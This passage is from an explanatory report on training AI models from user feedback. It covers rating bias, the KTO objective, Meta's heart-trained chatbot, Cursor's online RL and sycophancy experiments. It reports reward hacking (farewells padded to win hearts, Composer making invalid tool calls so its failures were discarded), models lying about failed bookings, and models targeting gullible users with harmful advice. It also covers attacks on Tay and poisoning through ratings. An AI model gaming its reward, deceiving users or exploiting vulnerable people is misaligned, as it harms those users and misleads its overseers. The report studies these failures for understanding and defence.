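Morandi and Viswanathan's remedy is to sort conversations by topic, estimate quality within each topic, and weight each topic by how often people raise it rather than how often they rate it. In simulations, the plain average was 25 to 43 percentage points away from the true quality. Their best version was off by 4 to 13 points, but only when they also gave it rough figures for how often users give a thumbs-up and how far thumbs-downs outnumber thumbs-ups. Similar methods without those figures were still off by 22 to 33 points.

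A perfect correction of this kind would estimate what share of all users were satisfied, including those who said nothing. It would not show that the invented chatbot's answers were right, because the people with the bad business plans would still count as dissatisfied. Somebody would have to check the answers against something other than the users' reactions.

### Whether a better interface gets better feedback

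Users may give so little useful feedback because chatbots make it hard. Sharma and colleagues point out that people can explain to a coworker what is wrong with a draft. They interviewed 16 people to find out why users who can do this so often tell a chatbot only "wrong" or "try again". Eleven regularly used chatbots for complex tasks such as coding and research, and five had little experience of doing so.

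The interviews suggested four barriers, which Sharma and colleagues derived from the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation:

- *Common ground.* The chatbot loses track of the goal, and the user gives up or starts a new chat. Ten of the 16 complained of such drift.
- *Verifiability.* The chatbot invents facts or sources, and checking whether it has acted on a correction takes so much effort that people skip it.
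- *Communication.* The chatbot apologises but seldom asks what the user means, and the user can't find the words. One participant said that "explaining why is hard".
- *Informativeness.* The chatbot does too much or too little, and the user replies with too little detail to help. Another participant admitted to simply reprompting "out of sheer laziness".

In each case the chatbot's failure makes the user less willing to explain, and the poor explanation makes the next answer worse. The inexperienced users often gave up early simply because they didn't know they could give feedback.

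Sharma and colleagues then built FeedbackGPT, a chat program that looks like ChatGPT but has extra tools for criticising an answer. Users can highlight a passage and comment on it, undo a step, or compare two versions side by side. If they can't say what is wrong, they can open a panel and answer questions generated by the model. Another tool suggests how to make a message clearer before they send it.

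Twenty people each did two writing tasks, such as a fellowship application. They used ChatGPT for one and FeedbackGPT for the other, in random order, and spent at least 20 minutes with each. The researchers then coded every piece of feedback.

| Measure | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback that referred to the goal of the task | 32% | 58% | Yes |
| Feedback specific enough to act on | 66% | 91% | Yes |
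| Feedback that was clearly expressed | 78% | 85% | No |
| Average length, in characters | 242 | 585 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with the finished text, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.91 | No |

The gains in goal-related and specific feedback are large for a change that didn't alter the model. They fit Mozilla's finding that YouTube users gave feedback more often when the button was easier to reach. A highlighted sentence marked "too formal" is far easier to act on than "improve the flow", and would make much better training data than a thumbs-down.

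But people weren't happier with their texts and didn't feel more productive. Nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them, and one said the comments added mental effort while giving more control. Some of the extra length may not be the users' own writing, because the program attached the highlighted passage to each comment it sent to the model.

Twenty people are enough to detect a big difference when each of them tries both programs, but too few to support much of a conclusion about people in general. They were volunteers from technology companies and universities who already knew how to use chatbots, and nearly two-thirds were men. Because they had a task to finish and a minimum time to spend on it, the study can't show how many people would use these tools without being asked. That matters because feedback is sparse largely because people don't bother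 to give it. The study also didn't test complaints about harm. Someone whose AI companion has just insulted them may have no trouble explaining what was wrong, and may not want to open a panel where the same model asks for more detail.

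## Training models on users' reactions

Most users won't explain what was wrong with an answer, but a company can still train a model on their heart reactions, complaints and keystrokes. Developers have been trying versions of this for about ten years.

### From Tay to BlenderBot 3

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Tay's website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Microsoft already had a chatbot, XiaoIce, with about 40 million users in China, and had given Tay filters and tested it with varied groups of people. But within 24 hours a group of users exploited a weakness that Microsoft had overlooked, and Tay began posting racist and sexist abuse. Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction*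 (2016) and took full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack.

Researchers still cite Microsoft's Tay as a warning about letting the public teach a chatbot, but in its apology the company didn't identify the weakness that attackers exploited. The attackers may have changed what Tay learned, or they may only have got it to imitate them during a conversation, which requires no training.

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a "self-feeding" chatbot that learned in a more controlled way. A classifier estimated from each message whether the user was satisfied. If so, the chatbot saved the message as an example of how people talk. If not, the chatbot asked, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and saved the answer. The researchers then retrained the chatbot on both kinds of data.

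Hancock and colleagues tested how often a chatbot could pick the right reply from 20 candidates. After training on 20,000 examples of human conversation, it was right 30.3 per cent of the time, and this rose to 39.7 per cent after training on another 120,000 examples from its chats with people. When it started with 131,000 human examples, the gain was much smaller, from 44.7 to 46.3 per cent. Training on 20,000 answers to the chatbot's question helped about as much as training on 60,000 ordinary messages. But training the chatbot on its own replies that people seemed to like reduced its accuracy from 30.3 to 22.7 per cent.

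The people in this experiment were crowdworkers paid to chat. In 2022, Meta opened its BlenderBot 3 chatbot to a less cooperative group, the adult public in the United States. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, planned to retrain it on these conversations in large batches instead of updating it live, which left time to remove bad data. They cited Tay as an example of what hostile users could do, and worried that users might not care enough to give useful feedback.

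Both worries had some basis. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) report in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* that crowdworkers judged 31 per cent of users' messages to BlenderBot 3 to be poor in quality. They judged 42 per cent of those, or about one in eight of all messages, to be rude or inappropriate.

### How a thumbs-up becomes a training objective

Standard RLHF compares two answers to the same message, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer. If one user likes a poem and another dislikes some tax advice, their ratings may differ because of the answers, the requests or the users. A rating may also be a reaction to something earlier in the chat.

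The missing pairs are a fairly small problem. Han and colleagues at Meta discarded one answer from each pair in a dataset and trained a reward model to predict whether the remaining answer had been the better or the worse one. This model was about 3 per cent less accurate at picking the better of two answers than a model trained on the pairs, and the gap became marginal with more than 100,000 examples.

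Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, found a way to train on single ratings without any reward model. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after two psychologists who described how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Training adjusts the model's weights to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = E[λ_y − v(x, y)]

For a reply with a thumbs-up, v(x, y) = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)).

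For a reply with a thumbs-down, v(x, y) = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)).

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the conversation up to the user's latest message, and y is the reply that the user rated.
- r = log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). Here π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training would give that reply, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability for a frozen copy from before the training. A positive r means that training has made the reply more likely.
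- z₀ is the average of r over the replies that the model in training now gives. It measures how far the model has drifted from the frozen copy, and it serves as the reference point.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5.
- β sets how quickly the effect of a rating levels off. A typical value is 0.1.
- λ_D and λ_U set how heavily liked ("desirable") and disliked ("undesirable") replies count, and λ_y is whichever of the two applies.
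- E is the average over all the ratings.

Before training, the two models are identical, so r and z₀ are both 0. With λ_D = 1, a liked reply has a loss of 0.5. Suppose training raises r to 10 for that reply while z₀ stays at 0. With β = 0.1, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.27. But if the model has drifted so far overall that z₀ is also 10, the loss is still 0.5. A crude change that affects everything the model writes therefore does little to lower the loss. The model has to become more likely to produce what was good about this reply in particular.

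A thumbs-up shifts the model's weights slightly to make that reply to that message more likely, and a thumbs-down does the opposite. Because all users share the same weights, each rating also has the same effect on similar replies to similar messages for everyone else. The formula doesn't include the user's reason for the rating.

A rating has the most effect when r is close to z₀ and almost none when they are far apart. If a user liked a reply that the model is now extremely unlikely to give, the rating barely changes the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this helps when the rating was a mistake, but it can also prevent the model from learning something difficult and necessary. They also prove that when people disagree about the same two replies, KTO with equal weights moves the model towards the majority's choice. This is reasonable for matters of taste, but the majority may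 well be wrong when the truth is unwelcome.

The weights matter because ratings are lopsided. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend that liked replies count for 1 to 1.5 times as much in total as disliked ones. Complaints from Google's programmers outnumbered their praise by seven to one, so each piece of praise would have to count 7 to 10.5 times as much as a complaint. A company that followed this advice would amplify praise, including praise for a chatbot that went along with improper requests. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that giving disliked replies more total weight may work better for goals such as avoiding toxic replies.

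In tests, KTO did slightly better than direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. With only one rated answer per message, a model trained with KTO beat a set of reference answers 63 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for DPO, and used 72 per cent less data. Those ratings came from research datasets, in which people had compared answers with some care. The results show that a company can train on single ratings, but not that ordinary users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are good enough to train on.

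### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

Meta kept the reward model and trained it on the hearts that users add to about one reply in 1,000. Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs because hearts best predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week, which is not quite the same as whether the replies had helped them. When the share of replies that got a heart on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user stayed were 8 per cent higher, compared with 5 per cent for thumbs-ups.

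The reward model learned from a million replies, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation. Meta chose the examples so that 10 per cent had a heart. The trained model scored a reply with a heart higher than one without about 85 per cent of the time.

The reward model could also predict fairly reliably, before a launch, whether a new version of the chatbot would get more hearts. Han and colleagues used it to score ten versions on the same 10,000 prompts, and compared the average scores with the change in hearts when Meta tried each version on users. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. Meta could not tell from the scores whether the answers were better, and the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues considered it useful only for improving tone and style.

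They then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The versions differed only in the weight given to hearts. In all three, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. In an A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts in training | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
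| Change in the rate of hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score (higher is better) | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that the 28 per cent increase means only 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The same version produced about 2,100 extra replies containing "bye". People often add a heart to close a pleasant chat, so in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart, and the model learned to say goodbye more often. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

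Some replies were absurd, such as one that answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. The aggressive version answered gibberish with one farewell after another. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. When a user was having a bad day, for example, the reply with the higher heart score offered encouragement and a list of resources instead of asking "What's on your mind?" The largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users may most want the chatbot to keep listening.

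The moderate version looks like a sensible compromise, since it lost little helpfulness and showed no obvious tendency to repeat goodbyes. But the size of its increase in hearts is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from under 1 per cent to about 19 per cent.

Refusals caused a less visible problem because Meta's reward model treats every reply without a heart as a negative example. Refusals that received no heart counted against the chatbot even when it was right to refuse and nobody had complained. Han and colleagues tried to filter out such cases with a small safety classifier, but it made little difference, and they relied on the separate safety score to counteract the bias. For the goodbyes, they suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, so that the chatbot isn't rewarded for a farewell unless the user wanted to leave.

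### Mining old chats for complaints

Since 2025, several teams have trained models on complaints that users type into chats, mostly using the WildChat logs, and report better results than Liu, Zhang and Choi did. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from users.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, found that in 26.5 per cent of user messages, the user tried again and gave some feedback. They had a small Llama model use this feedback to rewrite the replies that had disappointed users, then trained the same model to prefer the new replies to the old ones. An AI judge compared the model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones and preferred the Llama model's 32.5 per cent of the time before training and 52.0 per cent after.

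A control version went through the same steps but rewrote the replies without access to the feedback, and it reached 46.3 per cent. So about 14 of the 19.5 points came from training on rewritten replies in general, and about 6 from the users' feedback.

Filtering mattered even more. Jin and colleagues used an existing reward model to discard any new reply that scored below the old one, along with other low-quality examples. The method gained about 23 points on their main measure with these filters and 2.5 without them. Training on unfiltered user feedback therefore helped little, and a method designed to reduce reliance on annotators still needed a conventional reward model to work well.

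*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on users' complaints without using a reward model. It treats a reply that drew a complaint as the worse answer. The current model is given the complaint and writes a new reply, which becomes the better answer. After a round of DPO on these pairs, the improved model writes new replies and the process repeats.

The score of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters rose from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, the test built from real users' requests. On AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark, its win rate rose from 37.7 to 46.6 per cent, but only from 39.7 to 42.7 per cent after an adjustment for length, so much of the unadjusted gain may reflect longer answers. A rival method, which trained the model on replies that had satisfied users, reduced the WildBench score to 37.9. Wang and colleagues suggest that the fixed set of liked replies became outdated as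 the model changed.

DRIFT's weakness is that it doesn't check whether a complaint was fair. If a user rejected a true but unwelcome answer, the method treats that answer as the worse one and trains the model to avoid it.

*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) does check some complaints. Its researchers used the logs to train a reward model, which can score answers to new requests. An AI model sorted users' follow-up messages into five levels, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction, and chose the neutral level when the evidence was weak. Peng and colleagues recovered some likely praise from the neutral group and discarded the rest of that group, which left about 186,000 examples. They counted relevant follow-up questions as mildly positive, although people also ask questions when an answer confuses them.

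They then had the AI model look for complaints about justified refusals. It corrected 572 labels, or 0.3 per cent of the data. On a benchmark of sensitive requests, the smaller of their two reward models correctly preferred the refusal 90.4 per cent of the time with these corrections and 28.5 per cent without them. The corrections also made it favour refusals too often. On harmless requests, it preferred the helpful answer 72.0 per cent of the time with them and 97.0 per cent without. Evidently, a few hundred complaints about refusals, or a few hundred corrections to them, can change a reward model's preferences a lot.

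Peng and colleagues used the larger reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which raised its average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6. A conventional reward model raised it to 60.4. The model improved when it wrote new answers for scoring during training, but hardly at all when a fixed set of answers was scored in advance.

### Why accepted code may be a better signal

Cursor, which makes the programming tool mentioned earlier, trains models on what programmers do with its suggestions. Its Tab feature predicts the next edit as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts it by pressing Tab. The feature handles more than 400 million requests a day.

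Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25 per cent. The model therefore learns when to leave the programmer alone as well as what to suggest. Cursor's new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a rate 28 per cent higher. Multiplying the two changes (0.79 × 1.28) gives about 1 per cent more accepted suggestions for the same number of requests, so programmers got at least as much code that they wanted with fewer interruptions.

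By 2026 Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, which carries out larger programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report an A/B test in which 2.28 per cent more of its edits stayed in the code and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied messages. The gains are small, but Cursor can release a new version several times a day.

Accepting code is probably a better signal than liking a chat reply. Cursor gets a decision on every suggestion it shows, which avoids most of the selection bias in thumbs ratings. Accepting bad code also has consequences that liking a bad reply doesn't, since the programmer may have to repair the code minutes later. Cursor can also check later whether the code is still there, after the programmer has had a chance to run it and find mistakes.

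This still measures what programmers accept, not whether the code is correct. Code with a security hole can stay in a project for years because nobody has noticed the hole. GitHub instead uses a large reasoning model to grade its own edit suggestions against written criteria. This may catch faults that a hurried programmer would miss, but it again makes the AI developer's idea of a good edit the standard.

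Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties without writing better code. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program that reads files. Composer learned to make such requests on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures were discarded instead of penalized. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

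Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed when a model is trained on real users, because people trying to get work done are less forgiving than a benchmark. This is more convincing for code than for conversation. Meta also tested its models on real users, who gave 28 per cent more hearts to the version that kept saying goodbye. A programmer soon finds out that the work hasn't been done, but someone given bad advice about a marriage may not realise it for months, and the app may never record that they did.

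### Ratings in bad faith

Everything so far assumes that people rate honestly. Ju and colleagues simulated what happens when many don't. They trained a classifier on 200 labelled examples, about ten from each simulated user, to recognise unsafe messages. With honest labels, its error rate was 4 per cent. When half the users were "trolls" who gave the wrong label 80 per cent of the time, it rose to 31 per cent.

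The best defence in this test used the fact that trolls tend to offend repeatedly. It trained several models, each on part of the data, and compared each model's predictions with the labels in the part left out of its training. It removed all the labels from any user who disagreed with the predictions too often, and then removed other individual labels that disagreed. The error rate fell to 12 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for a filter that checked only individual labels. Looking at a user's whole record also helped to identify trolls in real BlenderBot 3 conversations.

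The filter was crude, however. Nearly half of the examples it flagged in the main test were honest. When trolls wrote only subtly offensive messages and labelled them all safe, the filter raised the error rate from 21 per cent without it to 28 per cent with it, perhaps because the false labels were consistent enough for the models to learn from.

Such a filter treats disagreement with the model's predictions as a sign of bad faith. Someone who objects to a slur that only their own community recognises will also disagree with the model, so the filter may discard their vote. Fan and colleagues wanted user feedback partly to gather this kind of local knowledge. A company could reduce this risk by having a person read the flagged complaints before discarding them.

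An attack doesn't need a crowd. Researchers have found that the ratings of a single ordinary account can implant false claims in small models.

An obvious defence is to limit how much each account can contribute. Suppose 1,000 people each give one honest rating and one attacker gives 1,000 hostile ones. Without a limit, the attacker supplies half the data. With a limit of five ratings per account, the attacker's share falls to about 0.5 per cent, and the attacker would need 200 accounts to supply half again. A limit may also improve a model that nobody is attacking. Jin and colleagues got better results with data from 1,268 users than with the same amount of data from ten users, and Peng and colleagues also found that more users made a better reward model.

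This defence conflicts with privacy. A company can limit an account's ratings only if it knows which ones came from that account, but Replika and Anthropic remove users' identities from feedback before using it. To set a limit, either company would have to count each account's ratings before removing identities, or keep a code that links ratings from the same person without naming them.

Companies can also test a model before releasing it. Cursor runs each new version of Composer through a set of tests and deploys it only if there are no significant regressions. These tests should catch an attack that makes the model generally worse, but probably not one that teaches it a single false claim about an obscure subject that they don't cover.

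None of these defences would have stopped Meta's model from saying goodbye, because the people who put hearts on farewells were sincere and no single account was responsible.

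## Sycophancy and manipulation when approval is the target

A model trained on people's approval can learn habits that are mostly a nuisance, such as repeatedly saying goodbye. It can also learn worse ones, such as giving unearned praise or claiming to have done work it never did, because people sincerely approve of these too.

### Why approval rewards influencing the approver

A thumbs-up depends partly on the answer and partly on what the user knows and feels. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to check a job application, and one reply lists eight mistakes while another calls the application excellent. A user who can't spot the mistakes may well prefer the praise. Training on the user's rating then makes similar praise more likely, whether or not the praise was deserved, because the rating is the same either way.

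A model can learn to flatter or manipulate users without intending to. If it occasionally flatters someone by chance, high ratings can reinforce those replies. Over many rounds, training can strengthen anything that reliably raises approval, including replies that do so by changing the user's mood, beliefs or decisions.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why users might approve of replies that harm them. People like to have their opinions confirmed. They rate advice long before they find out how it turned out, and they often can't see what the chatbot did on their behalf. Some users want the harmful behaviour and deliberately rate it highly.

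Paid annotators have many of the same weaknesses. But a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A user's messages and stored memories reveal much more, so training can produce different behaviour for different people. This is the purpose of personalisation, but it also makes it possible for a model to manipulate only the most susceptible users.

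### An early warning from simulated users

In November 2024, Williams and colleagues tested this in four settings on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each batch of conversations, the researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained the model on these with KTO, the method for learning from single ratings, and repeated the process with the updated model.

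| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | Encourage the habit, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a ticket or table | Hearing no mention of an error, although the booking tool had failed | Lie about the booking, discourage it or carry on as if nothing had happened |
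| Advice on trying something risky, such as smoking | The experience of having tried it | Leave out the drawbacks so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

At first, every simulated user was gameable, meaning the model could get positive feedback from them for a harmful answer. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wanted to take medicine from work, sell it and replace it after a big win. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to keep a close eye on the stock. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also developed harmful behaviour.

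Few real people in therapy would reward such replies, so the researchers next made most of the therapy users reject them. Even when only 2 per cent of these users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in that group while giving the others appropriate advice. It identified the gameable users from background notes that described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

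The model also learned to target gameable users from less obvious clues. In another version, gameable users liked red and the rest liked blue, and the model learned even faster to target those who liked red. In a version with identical opening messages, the model could identify gameable users only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with other users.

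### Why a 2 per cent minority is worth targeting

An invented example shows why training can favour such selective behaviour. Suppose 2 per cent of users are gameable, and approval runs from 0 to 1. Most users give honest answers 0.9, but gameable users give them 0.2 and prefer pandering.

| The chatbot's policy | Approval from ordinary users (98%) | Approval from gameable users (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
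| Honest with everyone | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.886 |
| Panders to everyone | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.508 |
| Panders only to gameable users | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.900 |

Pandering to everyone would sharply lower the company's ratings, so training would quickly discourage it, but pandering only to gameable users gets the highest score. Average approval would rise by 0.014, which would look like a small improvement on a dashboard even though every gameable user would now get harmful answers. Staff who read 100 random conversations would have a 13 per cent chance of seeing none with a gameable user.

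The policy works only if the model can identify these users fairly well. Pandering to an ordinary user by mistake lowers approval by 0.4, so the gain disappears if the model does this with about 3.6 per cent of ordinary users. With the error rates from the test with identical opening messages, targeting a 2 per cent minority would lower average approval. A chatbot with months of notes about each person would probably make fewer mistakes, so the memory that helps it personalise answers could also make targeting worthwhile.

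### Safety data, judges and tests that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by mixing standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce it in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up as much as 75 per cent of the data.

They also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned instead to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge missed much of this subtler steering, even though its input showed that the booking tool had failed and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception. In the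 therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the obvious cases, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that were left.

A company would not have detected the problem with standard tests. The researchers ran two sycophancy tests, one using quiz questions and the other using feedback on people's work, and a test for toxic language. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. The therapy model trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored the same as the original model. General tests are unlikely to include the cues that trigger targeted behaviour. Safety training improved the scores but barely changed the behaviour, so it could have given a company false confidence.

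A company is more likely to find the problem if it checks conversations from the users it trained the model on. In the tests, AI judges could recognise open encouragement of violence or drug use in such conversations but often missed subtle nudging. Outside evaluators usually can't run this check because they don't have the conversations.

These experiments used simulated users, and parts of the setup were artificial. The booking tool failed every time, and in the advice setting the simulated users enjoyed the harmful choice. The training also had a steady supply of the best and worst replies, whereas real users rate very few. The results therefore can't show how often a real product would manipulate people, but they do show that an ordinary training method can produce a model that finds and exploits a small vulnerable group, provided that the group consistently rewards this. Williams and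 colleagues also cite work by Wen and colleagues, in which training on the judgements of real annotators taught models to mislead them about factual and coding questions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an obviously sycophantic version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT's users, completing the release the next day. According to OpenAI, the new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April.

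For this update, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination may have caused the problem. It concluded that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a fuller account of the launch decision, based on The New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The company had created many candidate versions and A/B tested the best few on users. A version known internally as HH was the clear winner. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

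The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. Three employees said this team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI, however, wrote that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

The two accounts also differ on the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams found a single "culprit", too much weight on conversations that users liked. Neither account describes a test in which OpenAI removed only the thumbs signal, so it is hard to say how much that signal contributed. It can't have been the only cause of ChatGPT's flattery, because the version that OpenAI restored was from late March, before the signal was added, and chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic.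 OpenAI kept the March version partly because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier ones.

OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before future launches, offer an optional early trial to users who wanted to give direct feedback, and explain known limitations when announcing updates. These changes, together with its earlier promise to let testers' doubts block a launch, dealt with most of what had gone wrong.

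By late 2025 the results were mixed. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found it better at detecting mental health problems, although it could miss harmful patterns over a long conversation. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold. OpenAI kept its promise to offer a choice of personalities.

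But in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, warned staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 per cent more daily active users by the end of the year. That goal creates pressure to favour versions like HH, which people returned to more often, though it doesn't break any of the promises. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report any case in which testers blocked a version that users liked, which would be the clearest evidence that OpenAI had changed how it made these decisions.

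Figures in their article also make 2 per cent seem a reasonable share of vulnerable users to assume in an experiment. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another 0.15 per cent showed signs of possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Mental health professionals thought this might understate the risk, because people prone to delusional thinking could make up 5 to 15 per cent of the population. None of these groups is the same as Williams and colleagues' gameable users, who also have to reward the harmful replies.

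### Whether people prefer sycophantic answers

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people describing what they wanted from AI mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. Recent experiments suggest that people often prefer something other than truthfulness when they talk to a chatbot.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants read a chatbot's reply to somebody else's dispute and imagined the dispute was theirs. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some got a sycophantic version that took their side, and others got one that didn't.

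In both experiments, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic answers 9 per cent higher. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot 6 to 9 per cent more and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again. But the chatbot seems to have made their judgement worse. After discussing their own conflicts with it, people were 25 per cent more convinced that they had been in the right and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They called the sycophantic chatbot objective or fair about as often as the non-sycophantic one, so they don't seem to have noticed the flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published an expanded version in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

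These experiments may exaggerate how much people like sycophancy. In the live conversations, the researchers told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Participants may have preferred the sycophantic chatbot partly because the alternative was so harsh.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. All three had the same instructions on tone. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with about a third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more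 likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

Naveed and Fain found that people liked a firmer chatbot less, but did not find that extra flattery made them like it more. They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one instructed to be objective, two instructed to be sycophantic, and a default with no special instructions. Two hundred people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions.

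On a five-point scale, average satisfaction was 3.76 with the objective version and 4.41 with the default, and average trust was 3.73 and 4.26 respectively. The sycophantic versions' scores did not differ significantly from the default's. In a separate test, the objective version still gave the right answer 81.9 per cent of the time after repeated pressure, compared with 59.6 per cent for the default and 8.7 per cent for the most sycophantic version.

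The default version was already quite sycophantic, which may explain why adding more made no difference. If so, users' ratings would give a company little incentive to make its chatbot more flattering, but they wouldn't deter it either, because a version that gave in to almost every false claim would get about the same ratings as the default. Users did object loudly to GPT-4o's flattery, but milder flattery is harder to notice. GPT-4o's had become so extreme that the model described a café serving soggy cereal as having potential.

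These findings don't mean that users knowingly prefer false answers. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, and their instructions changed both how often the chatbot agreed and how warm it sounded. People may have disliked the objective version's manner more than its honesty. If so, a company could fix much of the problem by training its chatbot to disagree more kindly.

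### Models that side with their grader

So far, ratings have simply reinforced replies that people happened to like. But a grader, often an automated program, scores a model's answers during training, and the model might also form a belief about what the grader rewards and act on it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It's hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what its developers want whenever the grader rewards what they want.

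The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and memos which said that OpenAI's grader rewarded task completion by any means, while the company's leaders wanted honesty. They trained another copy on documents that said the reverse. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that they needed to finish a coding task.

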